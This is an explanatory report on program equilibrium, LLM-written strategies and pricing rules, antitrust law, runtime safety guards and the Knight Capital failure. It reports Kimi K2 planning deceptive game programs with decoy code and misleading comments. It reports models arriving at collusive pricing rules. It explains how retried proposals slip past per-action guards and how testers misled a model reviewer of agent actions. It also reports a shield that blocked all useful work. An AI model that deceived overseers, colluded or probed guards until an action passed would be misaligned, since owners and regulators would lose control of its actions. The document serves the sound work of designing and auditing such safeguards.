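FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues published in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", limits the length of the proof. DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own. If its proof system is sound, no program can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program will too.

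Two copies of DupocBot each seem to be waiting for the other, so it isn't obvious what they do. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, gives the answer. Let P be the claim that both copies cooperate.

1. If P has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. The proof system can verify step 1. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
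3. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about P can also prove P.
4. Both copies therefore find a proof of P, if the length limit is high enough, and they cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so by symmetry they must make opposite moves. No program can exploit DupocBot, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff. A script that cooperates by default can be exploited even if it searches hard for evidence of bad behaviour.

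These programs are far from practical because searching through all the proofs takes too long. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them. Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code over about two months. Some match-ups remain undecided because they depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

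#### Cooperation by simulation

A program can instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed that each program cooperate with some small probability without running a simulation. Otherwise, it would simulate the other program and copy its move. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two copies ends after about 20 levels on average. However, the program also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with an opponent that always defects.

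Reading code has also been difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

### How well language models read and write such programs

Language models are better at reading programs than those tournament entries were. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also tested versions without comments or class names, and versions in which every name was scrambled.

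| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were mostly following the programs' logic. They did worse on the 85 programs that use randomness, but some of those errors may be unavoidable. A program with a 5 per cent chance of defecting in each round will never defect in about 60 per cent of ten-round runs, so even a perfect reader would often predict a single run wrongly.

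These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The test was also narrow. It used one opponent and ten rounds, so a program that waits until round 11 to defect would count as cooperative.

#### Programs written to cooperate, win or deceive

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games under three instructions. The first was only to maximise its score. The second was to maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The third allowed it to mislead the opponent wherever that helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten stages, and before each new stage the model received the opponent's previous program.

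The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the second, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Players therefore cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

All three types earned the most against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it, but the damage was moderate. The deceptive type didn't do much better than its opponents. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers were strongest.

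The instructions clearly affected the code. GPT-4o classified the programs and found that the cooperative type mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. The deceptive type attempted exploitation most often and was the only type to use feints often. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, the model mostly adapted between stages, and in the prisoner's dilemma it settled on simple rules that copy the opponent's last move.

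One deceptive plan for the Coin Game was to simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the best move. The plan also called for the programmer, another call to the model that wrote the plan, to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment. It simulated the opponent's reply under bland names such as `score_after`, but a careful reader could have worked out what it did. Because the deception was explicit in the plan, an owner should keep an author model's plans along with the code.

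Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which each type grows when it earns more than the average. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population ended up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. A script that does well among cooperative scripts could therefore do badly if the mix changes.

DeepSeek-V3 was also asked to write programs that cooperate with similar code, even if it isn't identical. Pairs of programs written separately cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over ten runs. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. Models can thus avoid CliqueBot's requirement that the code be identical without prior agreement, at least when one model writes both programs.

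### Pricing rules that keep prices high together

When competing sellers cooperate, they keep prices high and their customers pay more. Economists worry about autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms learn to charge more than competitive prices without anyone telling them to. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much each action earns. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Q-learning pricers are of limited use in real markets because they need long training and rivals can exploit them. A language model, by contrast, can write a pricing rule in seconds.

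The market that Hillenbrand and colleagues studied shows how an innocent-looking rule can keep prices high. Two sellers with no costs offer the same product at whole-number prices from 2 to 10. In each of 50 periods, one unit sells at the lower price, and a coin flip settles ties. The sellers take turns to change their prices. Consider this rule:

- Start at 10.
- After making the sale, keep the same price.
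- After losing the sale, match the other seller's price.

Two sellers who both use it stay at 10 and earn 5 each per period on average. If one of them cuts its price to 9, it earns 9 in that period. The other then matches the cut, and each earns 4.5 from then on. These lower earnings cancel the initial gain of 4 after eight more periods, so cutting the price is profitable only if the game ends before then.

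| Other seller | Market price when facing the matching rule |
|---|---|
| Uses the same rule | 10 throughout |
| Undercuts by 1 at every turn | Falls from 10 to 2 by period 17 at the latest |
| Always charges 2 | 2 throughout |

A reviewer reading this rule would see ordinary price matching, which many shops advertise. The high price appears only when the other seller's rule is similar, so neither script contains the fault by itself.

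#### Rules that language models choose

Hillenbrand and colleagues had 966 people and several language models build rules for this market. Everyone played five games against a fixed partner and could revise their rule after each game. The average market price among people with no special help was 3.43. When the dashboard recommended a copying strategy with a starting price of 10 and let people select it with one click, the average rose to 5.28.

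The researchers told the models only to maximise their own average profit. Llama 3.3 produced lower prices than people did, while more advanced models produced higher ones. GLM-5 with its reasoning mode on produced the highest prices in the study, above those of every human group. Most of the models settled on copying strategies with high starting prices.

Prices depended heavily on which models were paired. The average price was 3.55 across 75 matches between a mix of models, close to the human figure. It was 5.20 in the 15 of those matches where both models had reasoning switched on. The models picked settings from a dashboard instead of writing free-form code, so programs with more options might behave differently.

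Other evidence also suggests that prices depend on the mix of sellers. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* that prices were lower when people could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm or take its advice than when they set prices alone, even though the algorithm was capable of colluding.

The wording of the request matters too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini models made repeated decisions in two market games. The models competed when told to maximise their profit in the current round only, but cooperated when the prompt explained how everyone could gain from cooperating and suggested punishing those who didn't. The second prompt comes close to asking for collusion, so this is weak evidence that models collude by themselves. But the result gives an owner another reason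 to keep the original request, since a regulator may want to see it.

#### A population test

To find this kind of fault, the owner has to run the script in many simulated markets with different rivals. They should include copies of the script, scripts that the same model writes for a competitor, scripts from other models, and simple rules such as always undercutting. The owner can then check three things:

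- whether the average price rises as more sellers use similar scripts
- whether the price stays well above the level that competing sellers would reach
- what happens after the tester forces one seller to cut its price once

If the other sellers' response makes the cut unprofitable, the scripts are sustaining the high price together. The third check matters because high prices can also have innocent causes, such as sellers that react slowly.

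The test depends on guesses about rivals, and real competitors may use scripts that the owner never imagined. Denying the script access to rivals' prices can help, because it then can't match them directly, though it might still react to a drop in its own sales. But it also can't promptly follow a competitor's price cut, even though doing so would often benefit customers.

### The law on shared pricing algorithms

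In the United States, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, so a court needs no evidence about its effects or the firms' intentions (*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, 2025). It is harder to decide whether sellers whose algorithms arrive at high prices have agreed to anything. The Cato Institute (2026) distinguishes two worries: competitors may coordinate through a shared pricing service, and separate algorithms may drift towards high prices independently. Enforcement has concentrated on shared services.

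Jain and Kiran (2025) report in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* that the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice told a court in March 2024 that hotel companies cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust law. In the best-known case, the government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on leases and occupancy, and that RealPage's software used it to recommend inflated rents. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the central difficulty is proving an agreement, because the landlords had handed their pricing to a common system.

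One allegation was that the software applied the calculated rent at once when it rose, but used an average that included earlier rents when it fell. A code reviewer could find this by comparing the two branches. The settlement proposed in November 2025 would require RealPage to treat rises and falls alike and let users set the feature's parameters. Hillenbrand and colleagues think such a standard may be too narrow, because the features they tested raised prices without favouring rises over falls.

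When competitors use scripts written by a language model, the model may be their shared supplier. Harrington (2024) quotes an OECD warning about firms that outsource their algorithms to the same programmers. Two competitors who ask the same model for a profitable pricing rule are in a similar position, although neither has contacted the other and the model's developer may know nothing about it. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington finds existing law inadequate even for ordinary software suppliers.

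Harrington has also proposed an economic test for an unlawful agreement to adopt a supplier's algorithm (summarised in Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*). If firms have such an agreement, the algorithm's prices will be higher when more firms adopt it, and adopters will charge more on average than other firms. A population test can check for the same pattern before deployment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring certification before AI agents may make market decisions.

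### Whether to disclose the script

Publishing a script lets outsiders audit it and can make a promise believable. A buyer who can read that the price is fixed at £850 has no reason to hold out for a discount. But the buyer also needs evidence that the published script is the one running. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their programs without the other noticing, reading each other's programs adds no stable outcomes to those of the ordinary game. Showing that a script passes certain tests isn't enough, because it could behave differently on any other input.

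Disclosure also reveals weaknesses. A buyer who reads the first bargaining script learns the £700 floor before the first session. Without the script, the same buyer would have learned it after eight offers, so secrecy protects the supplier for only one sale to a regular customer. Secrecy helps more when each buyer negotiates only once and buyers don't tell each other what they learned.

Disclosure between competitors can hurt their customers. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight programs could learn about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure the opponent was one they would cooperate with. When the available information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population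 reached it. The exact threshold depends on the programs chosen, but a small increase in openness between pricing scripts could change prices just as abruptly.

An owner can therefore give an auditor the complete script, including its reservation price, and tell customers only about commitments that still work once everyone knows them, such as a fixed price. Competitors shouldn't receive the script at all.

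## Checking each action while the policy runs

A script that has passed every test can still face a rival that nobody anticipated, just as a proven controller can end up running a machine that no longer behaves like its plant model. The owner then depends on the runtime guard, which checks each action before it takes effect.

### Keeping the guard out of the policy's reach

A guard is useless if the policy can edit it, use up its computing time or bypass it. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: the complex program can't corrupt the safety components, those components always run on time, and they keep working through every fault the design allows for. To prevent corruption, engineers usually run the guard as a separate program, ideally on a separate computer, and connect only the guard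 to the motor or the exchange.

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for scripts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in a physics laboratory to control trapped ions with nanosecond timing. Scripts can reach the hardware only through this filter. It first runs each script in a simulator and compares every operation with limits the operator has set for each device. It blocks the script if any value is out of range or if the script uses a device with no listed limits. A script that passes gets a permit that works once and only for that exact text.

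This filter acts before the run, so it checks only what a script does in the simulator. The simulated photon counter always returns zero, so if a script has one branch for a dark ion and another for a glowing one, the simulator runs only the dark branch. The filter rejects scripts in which it detects such branching, but a script can contain a disguised form of it. A guard on the running hardware would check whichever branch ran.

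Separating the guard from the policy also helps when a model rewrites the policy often. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that the safety guarantee can depend on the guard alone, so it holds even if somebody swaps in a hostile policy during a run. This requires that the policy can reach the machine only through the guard, and that the guard works out the full set of allowed actions without relying on anything the policy supplies.

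Many guards fail the second condition because they test only the current action. Suppose such a test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe actions. If the errors are independent, a policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions until one is accepted will succeed within ten proposals 40 per cent of the time, and within fifty proposals 92 per cent of the time. A policy can do this without being hostile, for example by adjusting its command slightly after each refusal.

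If the guard instead fixes the allowed set before receiving a proposal, retrying doesn't help. The chance of a violation over the whole run is then at most the sum of the guard's error rates at each step, plus any risk left over from the design. An owner who accepts a 1 per cent risk from the guard over 10,000 steps can therefore allow an error rate of one in a million per step.

### Fixed limits

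The simplest guard compares each command with a numerical limit. If both use the same units, no command above the limit can reach the machine. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tested language models on requests for a dangerous drone flight. The models refused in 48 of 110 trials and attempted the flight in the other 62. A geofence, a fixed boundary that the drone may not cross, blocked every attempt.

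However, a fixed limit doesn't account for what will happen next, so a machine can be within its limits and already unable to avoid a violation, like the trolley heading for the wall.

### Shields computed from a specification

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, solve this by working out in advance which actions could lead to trouble later. Their method turns a safety property into a guard called a shield:

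1. Write the property as a small state machine that records whatever matters about the past, such as how long a valve has been open.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment that includes everything that might happen after each action.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the policy chooses actions and the environment chooses what happens next. Remove every state from which the environment could force a violation.
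4. While the policy runs, allow an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states whatever the environment does.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres, and the level can't pass 99. After the valve closes, the level could fall by 3 litres before it may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. The game used to compute these two rules has 602 states.

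Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation, and that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a violation. Both results depend on the model covering everything the real environment does, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second.

When the shield rejects an action, the basic method substitutes any safe one, which may be a poor choice for the task. The policy can instead return a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. An author model can easily write a policy that does this.

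### Switching to a simpler controller

A guard can also hand control to a second controller. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the list, not to add, delete or change items. They then check that the result is in order, and they set a timer. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea. It normally flies on complex new software but stays within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's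 control laws, could handle.

A guard on a machine can check whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after a command, though it usually can't tell whether the command is the right one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there. Once the fallback takes over in a recoverable state, the machine stays in recoverable states. The guard therefore has to switch to the fallback before the policy takes the machine out of them.

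#### When to take over from a driver

For example, suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The guard checks every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the policy might accelerate the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared.

1. Before the next check, the vehicle could travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres.
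2. Its speed would then be 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 metres per second.
3. Braking from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 41.2 metres.

The total is about 43.2 metres. The guard must take over if the gap is smaller than that, because by the next check it could be too late. Without the delay between checks, 40 metres would be enough.

A guard that checks the proposed command can intervene slightly later. If the command is only to hold speed, the vehicle needs 42 metres. The policy may also brake by itself, in which case the guard does not need to intervene at 43 metres.

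The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the guard checks every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs 46.5 metres. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 53.5 metres, so a guard set for a dry road would switch 10 metres too late. The guarantee also requires the switch and the fallback to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller.

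The guard also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back once the system is safe and stable. If the guard switched back as soon as the gap exceeded the threshold for taking over, the vehicle could alternate between braking and accelerating, so the threshold for returning control should be noticeably higher.

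Verifying the fallback can be difficult too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace proof of the fallback's safety with checks made during operation. With these checks, neural networks in one case study provably avoided collisions between simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

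### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter alters a dangerous command just enough to keep the machine in a safe set, instead of handing over control. Most such filters use a control barrier function, a relative of the barrier certificates used in proofs. As *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) sets out, this is a function *h* that is zero or more exactly when the machine is safe. At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

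choose the command *u* closest to the policy's command, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge but hardly at all near it. The constant *α* sets how quickly *h* can fall.

For the vehicle, let *h* be the gap minus the braking distance. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, *h* is 50 − 40 = 10 metres. With *α* at 1 per second, *h* may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. At a steady speed it would shrink by 20 metres per second, and gentle braking at 2.5 metres per second squared reduces this to 10. The filter therefore replaces a command to accelerate with braking at 2.5, but leaves a command to brake at 4 unchanged.

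If a policy requests an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, this filter begins to restrict it when the gap is 72 metres, much earlier than the Simplex guard, which takes over at 43.2 metres. The earlier correction is gentler. Raising *α* to 5 would delay it until the gap is about 46 metres, but the braking would be harder. The filter guarantees that *h* never becomes negative if the equations are right, the necessary braking is always available, and the filter acts continuously. A real filter acts in steps, so it needs an extra margin like the one in the braking example.

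The formula can be simple enough for a reviewer to check. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), each traffic rule reduces to a single bound on throttle, brake or steering, and the guard moves an unsafe command to the nearest allowed one. But filters can chatter, meaning their corrections switch rapidly back and forth, which is why *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) prefers Simplex for small onboard computers.

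### Harm that adds up

All of these guards can let through a series of actions that are harmless one at a time but harmful together. One of Sha's examples of a controller that nobody can verify is a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. If the pump's guard allowed at most 1 milligram per press, sixty presses in an hour could still deliver 60 milligrams.

A cumulative limit solves this by including past actions in the check. If the limit is 6 milligrams an hour, the rule is

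allow the dose if *total over the past 60 minutes* + *this dose* ≤ 6 mg

After 5.5 milligrams, the guard blocks another full milligram but could allow half of one. The rule is still a safety property, so a guard can enforce it by blocking any dose that would break it. The same kind of rule can cap a trading policy's orders or a pricing script's total discounts.

If the total resets at the start of each hour, the pump could give 6 milligrams at 10:59 and another 6 at 11:01. The guard must keep the total outside the policy and preserve it through a restart, or a crash would reset the total to zero. If several copies of a policy act on one account, they need a shared total. Somebody also has to choose a quantity to add up, which is easy for morphine but much harder when the limit is meant to avoid exhausting a customer's patience.

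### Safe machines that get nothing done

A guard can earn a perfect safety score by stopping all useful work. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that their shield for simulated robot arms cut violations by 98 to 100 per cent on five of six tasks, but the robots completed none of the six. The researchers had placed a keep-out zone across the middle of the workspace, and the shield discarded the robot's entire command on 75 to 100 per cent of steps. They scored the shield only by violations, so the score did not reveal the problem. A filter that changed only the offending part of each command might have let some of the work continue.

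Linux shows how a guard can handle lack of progress when a good fallback exists. A scheduler decides which program runs on which processor, and a recent feature lets users load their own scheduler. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the kernel restores the default scheduler whenever it detects an error or a task that is ready to run but has stalled. The kernel can enforce this progress property, that ready tasks run before a deadline, because the default scheduler can take over at any moment.

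In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write schedulers that ran behind this guard with no model present. They tested 120 combinations of machine, main program and competing work. The schedulers improved the chosen measure of the main program's performance in every case, by 26.5 per cent on average, and remained stable during the tests. Average response times got worse in a few cases, because most programs were judged by their slowest 1 per cent of requests.

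The kernel's guard wouldn't have ensured that competing work was treated fairly, because it reacts only when a task has stalled completely. A scheduler can speed up the main program by slowing everything else without triggering the guard. The score used in the search therefore has to account for these slowdowns, and MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if the background work keeps a required share of its normal speed.

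### Shared sensors and missing fallbacks

If the policy and its guard read the same faulty sensor, both may be wrong at once. In the braking example, a radar that reports a gap of 60 metres when the real gap is 30 would mislead the guard as badly as the policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this problem in filters that use the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner. Duplicating the guard doesn't help if both copies use the same stream, but using a different type of sensor or algorithm makes shared errors less likely, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

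Better software can't fully make up for poor sensors. Wan and colleagues prove that, for two situations that need different safe decisions,

risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

where the last term is 0 if the sensors give the same readings in both situations and 1 if they never do. Suppose fog makes an empty road and a blocked one look identical. A guard that lets the vehicle proceed 90 per cent of the time when the road is empty must then accept at least a 90 per cent risk of letting it proceed when the road is blocked. The owner can only add a sensor or accept that the vehicle will often stop for nothing.

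Only some systems can stop safely when a monitor detects a problem. A robot arm can lock its joints, and in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) a monitor that did so cut the share of faulty runs that became unsafe from 46.1 to 10.6 per cent. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground, is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

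Some policies have no safe fallback. If a trading rule holds a large position while prices collapse, selling locks in a loss, but waiting may increase it. A guard can carry out the response the owner chose beforehand, but nobody can prove that the response is safe. The guard is more useful earlier, when it can limit how large the position becomes.

### How fast a guard has to be

A guard must finish its check before the action takes effect, so its speed determines where an owner can use it. The first row and the last two in the table below are rough illustrations. The middle rows come from the robot-arm monitor and from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which tested a neural-network filter on simulated robots.

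| Guard | Time per check | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a fixed limit | 1 microsecond | 0.02 millimetres |
| Learned barrier function | 0.42 milliseconds | 8 millimetres |
| Neural filter that switches to a safe action | 43 milliseconds | 0.9 metres |
| Neural filter that compares many actions | over 200 milliseconds | over 4 metres |
| Language model reviewing the action | 5 seconds | 100 metres |
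| Person reviewing the action | 2 minutes | 2.4 kilometres |

The simulated robots needed a command every 50 milliseconds. The faster neural filter barely met that deadline. The slower one preserved more of the robots' performance, but only because the simulator paused until it finished.

Slower checks also require a larger safety margin. If a language model took 5 seconds between checks in the braking example, the vehicle would need a gap of 260 metres. Review by a model or a person therefore suits actions that can wait, such as a large payment or a change of supplier. The guard should hold the action until the reviewer responds.

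Proofs can reduce the amount of checking needed. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a computer first proves in which states the policy will act safely. The shield lets every action through in those states and intervenes only in the rest. In tests, there were no violations and few overrides.

### Guards that are models, or that models write

The most detailed figures on review by a model come from OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for the coding agent Codex, which works freely inside a sandbox and needs permission for anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A separate model reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask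 the user after the other three.

On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, such as irreversible changes or unintended data transfers. It also refused 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in text the agent had read. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

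At a 90.3 per cent detection rate, and if misses are independent, an agent that tries 20 different overeager actions has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI limits this risk by stopping the agent after repeated refusals, and a guard on a written policy can do the same.

VeriGuard has a model write the guard in advance as Python code and then checks that code formally. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the undefended agent completed 42.1 per cent of its tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation.

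| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Halt only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Halt the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Both systems protect live agents, and much of their success comes from the agent's ability to read a refusal and try something else. A finished program can't do that unless the author model wrote a branch for refusals. Without one, the program will probably send the same command again, so its results would be closer to the rows without a new plan. Whoever requests the program should ask the author model to include this branch.

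In another respect, written policies are easier to guard. VeriGuard's checked code needs precise inputs, such as a user's role, and a language model has to extract them from the agent's text while the agent runs. The proof doesn't cover that step. A steel controller already returns its command as a number, so it doesn't need this extraction. The experiment also can't be used to measure how much the formal check contributed, because attacks had already fallen to zero before Miculicich and colleagues added it.

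### Leaning on the guard

An owner who knows that a guard will catch mistakes may accept a worse policy, and a search for policies can produce one without anyone intending it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways of training a policy behind a shield that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Penalising each rejected action teaches the policy to avoid most of them, but giving the rejected action the reward that its replacement earned leaves the policy no reason to avoid it. Either way, the shield must stay on after training. A language model that revises programs based on their scores also has no reason to avoid rejected actions if the scores ignore interventions.

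*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training a policy with run-time assurance, the engineering term for guards of this type, always risks making the policy dependent on the guard. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the guard fired on 80.6 per cent of steps in one version of a pendulum task, so a conventional controller controlled the pendulum most of the time.

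It can be acceptable for a policy to depend on its shield. On one drone mission in *Aero-VPA* (2026), a neural policy succeeded in 7 of 36 flights without its shield and in 20 of 36 with it. If the owner relies on that improvement, they have to approve the policy and shield together, and loosening the shield requires new tests. *FAITH* (2026) found that training a policy through its filter improved performance, because the policy learned to work with the filter's corrections.

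A guard can't supply skill that the policy lacks. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) put one shield around several language models working with files. For one model, the shield blocked every harmful deletion injected by the researchers, or 6.5 per cent of the model's calls, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The model itself caused the remaining failures. To separate the policy's skill from the guard's effect, an owner can score each candidate in the simulator with the guard on and off, and record how often the guard intervened.

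### Reading the intervention count

The intervention rate is the share of proposed actions that the guard blocks or changes. It can be very low when the policy and guard are well matched. In *LabGuard* (2026), which compiles written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots, the rate was at most 0.5 per cent and the robots' success rate didn't fall. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats a high rate after a change to the system as a sign that the policy and shield no longer match.

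An owner can use the intervention rate as an alarm by comparing it with the rate recorded at approval. If that rate was 0.5 per cent, 2,000 actions should produce about 10 interventions. If interventions were independent, chance alone would produce 25 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 2,000 actions. But interventions often come in bursts, because a policy that repeats a rejected command adds to the count each time, so it is better to count separate incidents.

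The alarm doesn't identify the cause. The policy may have met new conditions, a sensor may have drifted, somebody may have deployed the wrong version, or the guard's settings may be out of date. Interventions that recur in the same place usually mean the policy needs repair. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), shielding a controller against persistent obstacles took between 241 and 1,354 interventions over 200 runs, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, repairing the controller once for each new obstacle raised its success rate from 97 to 100 per cent and cut the total computing time from 573 seconds to 96.

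The count should also include actions that the system corrects silently. Linux, for example, counts the times a custom scheduler picks a processor that the task can't use and the kernel chooses another. Without this counter, the scheduler would appear to work normally even though the kernel was making some of its decisions.

An intervention rate that falls to zero also deserves attention, because the guard may be disconnected. The owner can check this by regularly sending the guard a forbidden command while the machine is switched off or the account is in test mode, and confirming that the guard blocks it.

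## Deploying, changing and stopping a policy: the practice of algorithmic trading

A limit is useless if the system that sends orders doesn't apply it. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on one of its accounts, but the limit didn't stop a faulty program from building up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. The fault came from how Knight had installed its software, so the case matters to anyone who approves a policy and leaves others to deploy it.

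### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault back nine years in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The program, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and filled each by sending one or more "child" orders to exchanges.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
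2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
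4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.
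7. Engineers searched for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, so the flag started Power Peg there too.

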